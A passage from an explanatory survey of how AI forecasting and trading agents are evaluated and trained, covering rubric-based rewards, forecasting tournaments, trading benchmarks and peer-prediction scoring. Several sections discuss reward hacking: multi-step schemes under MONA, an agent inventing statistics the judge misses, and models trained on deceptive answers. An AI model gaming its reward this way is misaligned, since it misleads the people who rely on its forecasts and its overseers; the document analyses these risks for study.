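| Evidence | Using reliable, current sources about the right event, and not counting repeated reports as independent |
| Inference | Separating facts from assumptions and considering competing scenarios |
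| Probability | Basing the number on something defensible, such as a base rate, and changing it in proportion to new evidence |
| History | Keeping a notebook that preserves conflicting evidence and doubts without distorting them |

Each dimension has three criteria, which the judge marks 0, 1 or 2. Dividing each dimension's total by 6 and averaging the five results gives a score U between 0 and 1. The reward for the segment is

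r = U if the segment has no fatal error, and r = −1 if it has one.

Fatal errors include inventing a fact, distorting the notebook, drifting to a different event or date, using a leaked outcome and giving impossible probabilities. For example, a segment with totals of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 6 earns 22/30, or 0.73, but it earns −1 if it contains one invented statistic and the judge notices.

The judge isn't given the outcome, which protects it from outcome bias. Its instructions also forbid it from making its own forecast. Because the reward doesn't depend on what happened, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't exaggerate forecasts the way it does with outcome-based rewards.

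Scoring by segment lets the judge separate good work from bad within one attempt. In one case, the agent gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 during a certain week, because it had found a daily high of $189.33. It later read that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast to 58% and then to 45%. The question resolved "no". An outcome-based reward would score the whole attempt on the final 45%, whereas the judge can mark down the segment that neglected the rules and reward the one that checked them.

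The team first trained the model to imitate example attempts at 1,646 questions. GLM-5.2 screened the examples for problems such as invented facts, but the team kept those whose forecasts turned out wrong. The team then used reinforcement learning with the rubric on 680 questions that resolved only after the training, so the model could learn from them without anyone waiting for the answers.

### What the rubric added

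The team tested its models on live questions from ForecastBench and Polymarket. In the plain setup, the agent has no notebook, everything it reads stays in one growing text, and the judge gives each attempt a single score. The team tried both PPO and GRPO. The table gives Brier scores, some calculated from the reported gap to the market.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
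|---|---|---|
| Plain setup, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Plain setup, rubric reward with PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Plain setup, rubric reward with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Notebook, untrained | Not tested | 0.193 |
| Notebook, imitation training | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Notebook, imitation, then rubric reward with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Notebook, imitation, then rubric reward with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
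| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, plain setup | 0.199 | 0.153 |
| Market prices | Not given | 0.134 |

The best version of DeepForecaster beat much larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, but those models didn't have the notebook. The Polymarket prices were more accurate than any of the AI systems.

On Polymarket, most of the improvement came before the team applied the rubric reward. The notebook improved the score by 0.028, imitation training by another 0.031, and the rubric reward with PPO by only 0.015. If the per-question differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, as in an earlier example, an evaluator would need about 350 independent questions to detect that last gain reliably. On ForecastBench, the rubric reward improved the score by 0.041, which would take only about 50 questions to detect. The ForecastBench result is therefore better evidence, although questions that resolve in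 the same few weeks may share causes. On FutureX, a third set of live questions, GRPO brought some improvement, but PPO did not.

The results in the plain setup are harder to explain. Training with PPO made the Polymarket forecasts worse, and the number of them on the right side of 50% fell from 88 to 82. GRPO, with the same rubric and training questions, improved the forecasts by 0.059. With the notebook, however, PPO did better than GRPO. Each row of the table describes one trained model, so luck in training may account for much of this.

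Chai and colleagues suggest that scoring each segment makes the rubric more effective. But unlike the plain models, the notebook models had also gone through imitation training, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

The trained model's confidence was more reliable. The PPO version was more than 90% confident in 26 of its Polymarket forecasts, and all 26 were right. When the untrained model was more than 80% confident, it was right only 77% of the time. A perfect record on 26 forecasts is weak evidence about rare errors, because a forecaster who is wrong 5% of the time would have a 26% chance of getting them all right.

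Some of the improvement may also come from learning to look up market prices, which the agent can access and the rubric accepts as evidence. For example, one version first gave a 4% chance that somebody would say "leprechaun" in a television episode. It raised this to 94% after learning that a central character was half-leprechaun and finding a high price for "yes" on Polymarket.

### The missing comparison with outcomes

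Chai and colleagues argue that outcomes are a slow and noisy reward, but they didn't train a matching model on outcomes. Their results show that a rubric reward can improve forecasts in some setups, but not that it works better than an outcome reward. The outcome-trained forecasters described earlier also improved considerably, but they were built on different models and answered different questions.

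The team could run this comparison at modest cost. Many of its training questions resolved within three to seven days of the forecast date. Once all 680 had resolved, the team could train another copy on the Brier scores of its forecasts, using an archive of articles from before each forecast date. It could also reward a third copy only for formatting its answers correctly, as Levy did in the coin-flip experiment. If that copy improved too, the gains would be due to practice with the notebook rather than to the rubric.

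### Exchanging noise for bias

Chai and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for their method. Let R be the final reward for an attempt, such as the negative Brier score of its forecast, and let V₀ and V₁ be the expected values of R at the start and end of a segment. Outcome-based training credits the segment with R − V₀. An ideal rubric would credit it with V₁ − V₀, which is how much the segment raised the expected reward.

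The two credits are equal on average, because V₁ is the average of R given everything up to the end of the segment. But V₁ − V₀ leaves out everything that happens afterwards, including luck in the outcome. The theorem shows that using V₁ − V₀ makes the segment's contribution to training less noisy without changing its average.

For example, suppose an agent's expected reward is −0.25 before a segment. During the segment it finds an article that supports a 70% forecast, which raises the expected reward to −0.21. The ideal rubric gives the segment +0.04 whether or not the event happens. An outcome-based reward gives it +0.16 if the event happens and −0.24 if it doesn't. These also average +0.04, but with a standard deviation of 0.18. By the earlier formula, an evaluator would need about 165 such segments to tell reliably that the search was worthwhile.

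The theorem assumes a rubric that measures how much each segment improves the expected reward. The team's rubric adds up fifteen marks for good practice, and nothing in its formula ties those marks to outcomes. A careful, well-documented segment that finds nothing new could score close to 1 without improving the forecast. The theorem therefore describes what a rubric should measure, but it isn't evidence that this one does so.

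The paper extends the result to imperfect rubrics. If all segments have equally large effects on the model, an imperfect rubric gives a more accurate update than the outcome as long as its typical error is smaller than the standard deviation of the outcome-based credit minus that of the ideal credit. For example, if segments typically raise or lower the expected reward by 0.04 and luck adds noise of 0.18, the rubric's error can be almost 0.15. A rubric that scored every segment zero would have an error of only 0.04, so it would meet this condition while teaching the model nothing.

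This odd result arises because the condition concerns a single segment. Luck averages out over many segments, but a bias in the rubric doesn't. If the rubric overvalues some habit by 0.02, outcomes give a better estimate of that habit's value after about 90 independent examples of it. With only five examples, the outcome-based estimate is typically off by about 0.08, so the rubric is much more accurate. Rubrics can therefore help most where outcomes are scarce, as in strategy, but their bias is also hardest to measure there.

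### Whether better reasoning means better forecasts

A rubric's bias depends on whether reasoning that scores well produces better forecasts. Comparisons between models suggest that it does. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 score the reasoning that several models wrote about questions from Kalshi, a betting market. Claude gave 1 to 5 points for each of five qualities, such as the choice of sources and how well the final probability followed from the reasoning.

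GPT-5 had the best average reasoning score, 3.88, and the best Brier score, 0.184. Llama 4 Scout had the worst reasoning score, 2.68, and a Brier score of 0.219. Across the eleven models with published reasoning scores, those that reasoned better tended to forecast better. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.87, which is negative because lower Brier scores are better. However, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost identical Brier scores (0.198 and 0.197) despite reasoning scores of 2.79 and 3.57.

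Yang and colleagues also had people grade 170 of the predictions without knowing which model had made them or how the AI judge had scored them. On average, their grades differed from the judge's by less than half a point. But GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4's scores also differ by about half a point, so the check is reassuring only about large differences between models.

Strong models tend to forecast well and write well, so a judge who cared only about good writing might produce a similar correlation. But training compares attempts by the same model at the same question, so the judge must be able to tell which attempt is better.

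*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer by comparing correct forecasts with incorrect ones. Its forecasting agents answered questions that had already resolved, using only articles from before a simulated date. Another AI agent, which knew the outcome, then wrote an account of the events that led to it. The team measured how many of a forecaster's sources the account also used. In some tests the forecasters also drew diagrams of causes, and the team counted how many of the account's five most important events each diagram included.

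| Setting | Measure | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram without search | Key events found | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search without diagram | Relevant sources | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and diagram | Key events found | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Search and diagram | Relevant sources | 62.6% | 48.0% |

Only the last row shows a large gap. Drawing a diagram also didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Agents that could search were right 68.8% of the time without a diagram and 64.4% with one. Chi and colleagues think the agents struggle to turn the evidence they find into a good probability.

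These scores may also contain outcome bias, because the account explains what happened. For example, a forecaster might rightly give an event a 30% chance, mostly because of obstacles, and the event might happen anyway. An account of why it happened may barely mention those obstacles, so the forecaster's sources would look irrelevant.

The accounts contain mistakes too. People checked 492 of the events in them and accepted 68%. They rejected 23% for factual errors, usually because the cited article didn't support the event or the date was wrong.

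The closest test of what training needs is in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026). Chang and Geng gave four models puzzles about cause and effect in which the obvious answer is wrong, and had each model try again after criticism. For each of 132 puzzles, they picked the attempt with the best reasoning score, then compared the accuracy of these picks with that of random picks. The table shows the results from one version of the experiment. The last column shows the accuracy of always picking a correct attempt when there was one.

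| Model | Random attempt | Best reasoning score | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.7% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.2% | 71.2% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69.7% | 68.9% | 70.5% |

Choosing by reasoning score was no better than choosing at random, even when better attempts were available. Chang and Geng suggest that good reasoning and correct answers may be separate qualities, but they accept that the score may contain no useful information. With 132 puzzles, they could also have missed a small benefit. The puzzles aren't forecasts, and no language model was trained on the score, so the result is a reason for caution about rubrics in general, but not direct evidence against DeepForecaster's rubric.

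Chang and Geng also give a reason not to rely on outcomes alone. In the earlier example, companies buy rivals when their own sales are falling. An adviser who blames the purchases for poor results may predict as well as one who blames the falling sales, so a reward based on outcomes can't separate them. In a simulation of a similar case, a learner rewarded only for outcomes became 99% confident in a causal link that didn't exist. Another learner, which could change the supposed cause and record what followed, put the probability of the link at under 2%. A judge who only reads the reasoning can point out that falling sales might explain both the purchases and the poor results, but can't run an experiment to check.

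### Approving each step in advance

A process-based reward can also stop a model from being rewarded for schemes that nobody understands. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues, addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which a model takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way that the developers didn't intend.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward in June can reinforce a step the model took in March. Suppose an adviser persuades a company in March to leave an unpredictable market, which makes the adviser's June forecasts easier and improves their scores. Training would reinforce the March advice even if it harmed the company.

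Under *MONA*, training gives each step only its immediate reward plus an approval score. An overseer sets the approval score by estimating how much the step improves future prospects, without waiting to see what follows. The June scores therefore have no effect on the March advice, which is reinforced only if the overseer thought leaving the market was a good idea. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

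*MONA* doesn't remove every opportunity for reward hacking, because the model could still win approval for a single step with a misleading argument. The paper describes this as an easier problem than a hidden plan spread over many steps. The method also limits what an adviser can learn, because a step whose value the overseer can't see earns no approval, even if it later succeeds.

### Reasoning that only sounds good

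The main objection to all these methods is that a judge may reward reasoning that only sounds good. Over thousands of training attempts, whatever the judge overrates will become more common. DeepForecaster guards against some of this by instructing its judge not to reward length, self-praise, the rubric's vocabulary or the number of searches.

After training with the rubric, the agent's responses were still 14% longer with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO. The extra text was mostly reasoning. It may have helped the forecasts, or the judge may have preferred longer answers despite its instructions.

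The penalty for invented facts works only if the judge catches enough of them. If an invented statistic would raise a segment's score from 0.6 to 0.9 when the judge misses it, inventing it raises the average score unless the judge catches at least 16% of such cases. The judge also has only one good chance to catch the statistic. Once it is in the notebook and the software has deleted the search results, the judge of the next segment has instructions to treat the notebook as valid background.

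Unlike a proper scoring rule, a rubric is only a loose guide to the exact probability. A judge could find both 34% and 45% defensible for Campbell's and give both forecasts full marks. Developers could therefore use the rubric to penalize bad research and a proper score on resolved questions to tune the probabilities.

The best reply to the objection is that developers can check a rubric against outcomes without training on them. They would take two attempts by the same model at each question, score the reasoning before the question resolves, and later see whether the attempt with the higher rubric score also had the better Brier score. If the difference in rubric scores and the difference in Brier scores had a correlation of 0.1, they would need about (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² = 784 independent questions to detect it reliably. DeepForecaster's training produced four scored attempts at each of 680 questions,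 so its developers already have nearly enough data to detect a correlation that small.

Developers would have to repeat this check during training, because a rubric that gives higher scores to an untrained model's better forecasts may stop doing so once the model has learned what the judge rewards. The PPO model in the plain setup may be an example. If its rubric scores rose during training, as intended, they rose while its Polymarket forecasts got worse.

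## Live records of forecasting tournaments and trading agents

Developers can also check an adviser by entering it in public tournaments on questions that haven't resolved yet, or by letting it trade. The resulting record is a better measure of skill when it contains more separate results and luck affects each one less.

### Professionals against bots

The forecasting site Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI forecasting systems (bots) compete with ten professional human forecasters (Pros). Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and does the same for ten bots. On yes-or-no questions, the head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores, and is negative when the Pros do better. A score of −20 means the Pros gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for example 55%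 compared with 45%.

Metaculus chooses the ten bots by their results on questions that the Pros don't answer, so luck that helps a bot make the team can't also raise its score against the Pros. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and Metaculus compared the bot team with the Pros on 99 of them.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
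| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the interval beside it was calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. Metaculus points out that the bots' true score could have been −15 throughout the first four seasons, since that value lies inside all four intervals, although the bots seemed, if anything, to be falling further behind. The jump between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so luck is a very poor explanation.

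Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. They took nine of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard in spring and six in summer, including the top four. In spring, the best bot on its own would have scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Someone who consults a single bot may therefore get worse forecasts than the team results suggest.

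### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

Wilson's p-value means that if the two teams were equally good, 93.5% of tournaments like this one would show a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction. It isn't the probability that the teams are equally good. A tournament with only two questions would rarely find a significant difference even between an expert and a novice, so the lack of one may mean only that there were too few questions.

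The interval is more informative. The summer data make it unlikely that the bot team is more than about 7 points worse than the Pros, which is progress from 20 points a year earlier, but they are also compatible with a 5-point lead for either side. Metaculus likewise warns against treating its spring result as a tie.

To show that the teams are equally good, an evaluator would have to decide how small a gap counts as equal and collect enough questions for the whole interval to fit inside that margin. In spring, the scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so a margin of 2 points would require at least 320 questions. By the earlier sample-size formula, reliably detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,700 questions, or seventeen tournaments as large as the spring one. At three tournaments a year, that would take more than five years, and the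 bots would have changed long before then. Detecting the 20-point gap of 2025 required only about 35 questions, even though the scores varied more that season.

### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found likely parity between AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own benchmark. It tested whether the AI systems were less accurate than the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but the lower values are less consistent with it. If Google DeepMind's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would trail them by at least this much only 14% of the time. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

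The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counts 57 resolved questions from forecasting platforms and 521 generated from datasets such as share prices. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On platform questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus calculates an adjusted score of −0.0173 for the superforecasters (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016) and −0.0220 for Cassi AI (−0.0403 to −0.0055), where lower is better. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

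Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 seldom updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, though they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

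Forecasters on ForecastBench also see a recent market price for each question taken from a forecasting platform, so a system can score respectably by copying that price. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were significantly more accurate by an ordinary test, and neither result remains significant after correcting for the 527 tests. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and luck alone would make about two of those look significantly better. Dominus still takes the results for Cassi AI and the superforecasters seriously, because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

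Subtracting the market's score makes it easier to compare forecasters who answered different questions. It wouldn't change what a model learns from GRPO, which already compares rollouts on the same question.

### One model, two returns

A forecaster can score well by matching the market price, but a trader has to beat it to make a profit. DeepForecaster was more accurate than much larger models on Polymarket questions but less accurate than the market prices. Trading results are also noisier than forecasting scores.

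*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured this noise with rta-bench-1, a benchmark that replays three periods of the US stock market: the rise of January to November 2026, the fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Unlike live trading, a replay can be repeated. Each agent started with $100,000, read prices and headlines after every fifth trading day, and could hold shares in up to 10 of 56 large companies.

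The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.2 3B. None was its maker's strongest model, so the results may not hold for stronger ones.

Across 91 runs, changing only the random seed shifted a model's return by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The best and worst models of 2026 had average returns 8.7 points apart. By a rough calculation, if six equally good models had one run each, differences in random seed alone would typically put the best and worst about 12 points apart. Wang ran three of the models several times, which makes their averages more reliable, but the ranking could still be mostly luck.

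Replaying a period with more random seeds would average out the luck in a model's choices but not the luck in the market, because even a thousand replays of 2026 would cover only one year. Replays can also make a strategy look skilled if they leak later information. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, a simple rule for trading on company news earned 0.32% per trade, because some headlines came out after the closing price at which the rule traded. With the correct publication times, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

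### Taking the market out of a return

An agent that only holds shares will do well in a rising market. Factor adjustment removes this part of the return. Wang compared each run's daily returns with four factors, or sources of return common to many shares: the whole market, smaller companies, growth companies and recent winners. A run's exposure to a factor is how much its return tends to move with that factor. Alpha, the usual measure of skill, is the return left after subtracting the returns from these exposures.

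Suppose shares beat Treasury bills by 8 percentage points in a year, and an agent's portfolio tends to move 0.7% for every 1% the market moves. The portfolio's market exposure then accounts for 5.6 points of return. If the agent beat Treasury bills by 7 points, the remaining 1.4 points are its alpha.

No run had a statistically significant alpha, and exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, measured by the absolute size of its parts. The lack of significance is only weak evidence against skill in a single run, because alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. An evaluator would need about 16 years of trading to reliably detect an alpha of 5% a year, which would be a strong result for most fund managers. The average alpha over all runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these agents as a group probably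 had no useful skill at choosing shares.

The same adjustment could improve a training reward. One rollout might keep 90% of its money in an index fund, and a more cautious one 30%. In 2026 the market rose 12.1%, so the bold rollout would have earned 10.9% and the cautious one 3.6%, ignoring interest on cash. In 2022 the market fell 18.6%, and they would have lost 16.7% and 5.6%. Rewarding returns would therefore teach a model to be bold if the training data came from 2026 and cautious if it came from 2022. With alpha as the reward, both rollouts would get about zero in either year.

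However, factor adjustment removes only the risks someone thought to include. Oz, the unskilled fund manager in Foster and Young's example, sold options on an event that could be unrelated to the stock market. In a year without a crash, almost all of Oz's 11.5-point lead over Treasury bills would still count as skill after the adjustment.

Wang also compared the agents' decisions with random ones. For each purchase or sale, Wang replaced the share with a random one from the same sector, kept the day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill should beat half of these random versions on average, and the agents beat 54%. Seven of the 91 runs ranked in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%, compared with the four to five expected in each by chance.

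The shares that the agents bought beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by an average of 1.01% over the next twenty trading days, but this is little evidence of skill because the shares they sold beat it by 0.94%. Wang had chosen the 56 companies from today's largest, so most of them had done well whatever the agents did.

A developer could reward each purchase by how far its return beat the average return of shares picked at random from the same sector on the same day. This would remove luck due to market and sector movements, but not luck specific to the company, such as a factory fire. The comparison is possible because the prices of shares the agent didn't buy are public. A company that launched in Spain can't look up how it would have done in Norway.

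### Two fleets with other people's settings

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of trading agents that their company operated between February and August 2026. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. The median account lost about half its value, and only 16.2% made a profit. Fees of 2.3% on every trade contributed to these losses.

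In the second fleet, users set up more than 500 agents to trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and allow leverage. With leverage of 5, a 1% fall in the price costs the trader 5% of the money behind the position. If losses use up nearly all of that money, the exchange liquidates, or closes, the position. Most of the agents' accounts used pretend money at real prices.

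The agents did not account for how risky each asset was. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile prices had been. The median leverage was 5 in every group, although prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the least volatile. Liquidations rose from 0.7% of positions in the least volatile group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

Liquidations ended 205 positions, or 3.2%, but accounted for 74% of the gross loss. Most of these liquidations came from one combination of user settings that covered about 11% of positions. About 1.4% of the other positions were liquidated, so if liquidations were independent, about half of all runs of fifty such positions would have none. These agents resemble the adviser in the earlier example, who looks good until a rare disaster. The simulation also liquidated positions later than a real exchange would,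 so it probably understated the danger.

The fleet couldn't predict the direction of prices well enough to profit. Barton and colleagues compared 8 trading styles, 6 prompt designs and 9 groups of agents, and none was reliably profitable. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of 353 completed trades, while human traders on the same exchange made money on 50% of 16,009. The human sample included only accounts worth $1,000 to $100,000, which may overstate how well humans did by leaving out people who had lost nearly everything.

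Stronger models might not have helped. The team gave three models, including Claude Fable 5, the same 416 trading situations from the fleet's records and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. The test covered only seven days, so it could have missed a small advantage.

Luck made small differences between agents meaningless. In one case, an agent lost $88 while an identical agent started fifteen minutes apart gained $21. The team found that treating positions as independent made intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day depend on the same market. The 6,400 positions therefore provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones.

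In 45% of purchases, the agent wrote down how far the price could move before liquidation. It didn't then choose smaller positions, and 5.8% of those positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. The calculation probably didn't cause the losses, since agents may have made it more often when planning an aggressive trade. But a process-based rubric that gave marks for stating the risk would have rewarded these agents without making them any safer.

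### Winners and the people nobody interviews

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander describes meeting the founders of AI forecasting companies at a conference on prediction markets. One said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, the betting market. Another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which is arranged so that rises and falls in the whole market roughly cancel out. Alexander says the second result could be luck but believes both founders, partly because long-running trends had suggested that AI would overtake the best human forecasters around this time.

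Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a method only by those who succeeded with it. Someone whose AI lost its $35 has little reason to start a company or present the result at a conference. In the first fleet that Barton and colleagues describe, more than 550 account owners could have reported a profit. Someone who met only those owners would not have guessed that the typical account lost half its value.

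The $2 million in the Kalshi story could have come from a short run of all-in bets or from thousands of small ones. Winning sixteen even-money bets in a row, with everything staked each time, would turn $35 into $2.3 million. A bettor with no skill would do this about once in 65,000 attempts. A bettor skilled enough to win 60% of such bets would do it about once in 3,500 attempts and would otherwise lose everything. If the money came from thousands of small bets, luck would be a much less likely explanation.

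To judge the story, one would need to know how many bets the AI made, how large they were, whether the founder had other accounts that failed, and how many other people tried something similar and how they fared. If the losers used much the same methods as the winner, the $2 million would be poor evidence that the methods work. To judge the 25% claim, one would need to know whether other portfolios were abandoned, how long the record is, and how much its returns varied.

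FutureEval's spring tournament provides better evidence about Preseen, the company behind the Kalshi story. One of Preseen's bots came second of 173, averaging 18.3 points more than its rivals on about 290 questions (95% interval 13.5 to 23.0). That average is more than seven standard errors above zero, while the luckiest of 173 equally skilled bots would typically be less than three above. The number of entrants is public, and Metaculus ranks bots by total rather than average score, so a few lucky forecasts aren't enough to win.

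This shows that Preseen's bot forecasts better than most other bots, but not that it can turn $35 into $2 million. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) also cautions that placings in open tournaments are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. De Neufville works with Preseen, which came third in one such tournament, the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup.

### Which record reveals skill sooner

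A forecasting tournament scores each question separately, while a trading account compounds all its decisions into one return. An account that gains 50% and then loses 50% is down 25%, and one oversized bet can outweigh a hundred sensible ones. This is why 99 questions were enough to show that the bots had nearly caught up with the Pros, while a year of trading was too short to distinguish an alpha of 10% from none.

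Evaluators can recover some of the lost information by scoring a trader's decisions one at a time. The 9,101 purchases and sales in Wang's 91 runs averaged −0.10% against the S&P 500 over the next five trading days, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. This interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a small advantage for these agents.

A strategic adviser's record would have the weaknesses of both kinds of record and few of their strengths. It might contain five decisions a year, too few for the averaging that works in a tournament, and one of them could outweigh all the rest. A company could adjust the result of a merger for how its rivals did over the same years, just as a board could remove the effect of the oil price from an executive's bonus. But it couldn't replace the merger with a random alternative and look up the result.

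## Rewards for questions that will not resolve in time

Some of a strategic adviser's forecasts won't resolve for decades, if they ever do. Developers can score the reasoning with a rubric, or replace the missing outcome with something they can observe sooner: other advisers' answers, a market price, a later forecast, or how consistent the adviser's own probabilities are with one another. These substitutes are often less noisy than outcomes. But several of these rewards would penalize an adviser that is right when everyone else is wrong, which is when decision makers need it most.

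### Scoring answers against other answers

The simplest method rewards an adviser for giving the same answer as another adviser. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) note in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that this elicits only common knowledge. An adviser who has noticed something unusual gets a higher reward by not reporting it.

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict another answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version with three roles. A source and a target answer the same question, and a third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. The source's reward is

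ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

For example, suppose a plan is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and each adviser independently reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. Two honest advisers then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The expert initially gives each answer a 50% probability, so the source earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the two answers match and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if they don't. The table gives the expected reward of an adviser who has concluded that the plan is flawed.

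| Adviser's answer | If the other adviser is honest | If the other adviser always says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | +0.07 | −0.45 |
| "Sound" | −0.21 | +0.31 |

An adviser gets a higher reward for answering honestly if the other adviser is honest. If the other adviser says "sound" regardless of the evidence, the first gets a higher reward by also saying "sound", and both then get higher rewards than two honest advisers would. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which neither adviser can gain by changing its answer alone and nobody learns anything about the plan.

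Copying earns a high reward only while the expert keeps assuming honesty. An expert that noticed the pattern would predict "sound" with certainty before seeing the source's answer, and the reward would fall to zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward when the experts are also rewarded for accurate probabilities and everyone starts with the same beliefs. Even then, two advisers who always swapped "sound" and "flawed" would earn as much as honest ones, because their answers would predict each other equally well. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) finds the same exception for a related reward.

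Qiu and colleagues also used peer prediction as a training reward. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then had four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions in subjects from mathematics to law. An expert model with 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the team trained the inaccurate model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy without an answer key, and worked better than using scores from an AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

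The training made little difference to an undamaged model, so the experiment mainly shows that peer prediction can restore honesty, not that it can teach a model something new. The questions also had known answers, which the team used only to check the results. In a separate evaluation, the scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). Strategic questions are probably more like those in the humanities and general knowledge than those in mathematics.

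The reward also depends on who the peers are. In one test with four copies of a model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two copies were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers usually scored higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

An adviser that correctly disagrees with the majority can still score well if it can also predict the majority's mistake. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. An answer such as "the plan is flawed, but most reviewers will miss the loophole" helps the expert predict that the target will say "sound", while answering only "flawed" doesn't.

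### Paying for surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is kinder to minorities. Each adviser gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An adviser earns a high score if its answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. This part of the score is

ln(actual share ÷ typical predicted share),

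where the typical share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Advisers also earn a score for predicting the shares well, which is at most 0.

For example, suppose 30 of 100 advisers find a flaw in a plan and predict that 30% of the group will say "flawed". The other 70 miss it and predict only 10%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 14%.

| Answer | Share of advisers | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
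|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | 30% | +0.77 | 0 | +0.77 |
| "Sound" | 70% | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.33 |

The minority wins because the people who missed the flaw didn't expect so many others to find it. If everyone said "sound" and expected everyone else to say it, they would all score 0.

A lone dissenter does much worse. If one adviser in a hundred finds the flaw, and the rest expect 5% to say "flawed", the dissenter's answer scores about −1.6. The method can also reward a false belief that is more widespread than people expect, such as a rumour. Using a hundred copies of one model as the group would add a further problem, because the copies would mostly share the same knowledge and blind spots.

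### Predicting what a skilled group will say

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of a skilled group. Karger and colleagues introduced it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The idea is that forecasters who expect the group to look hard for the best answer should look for it too.

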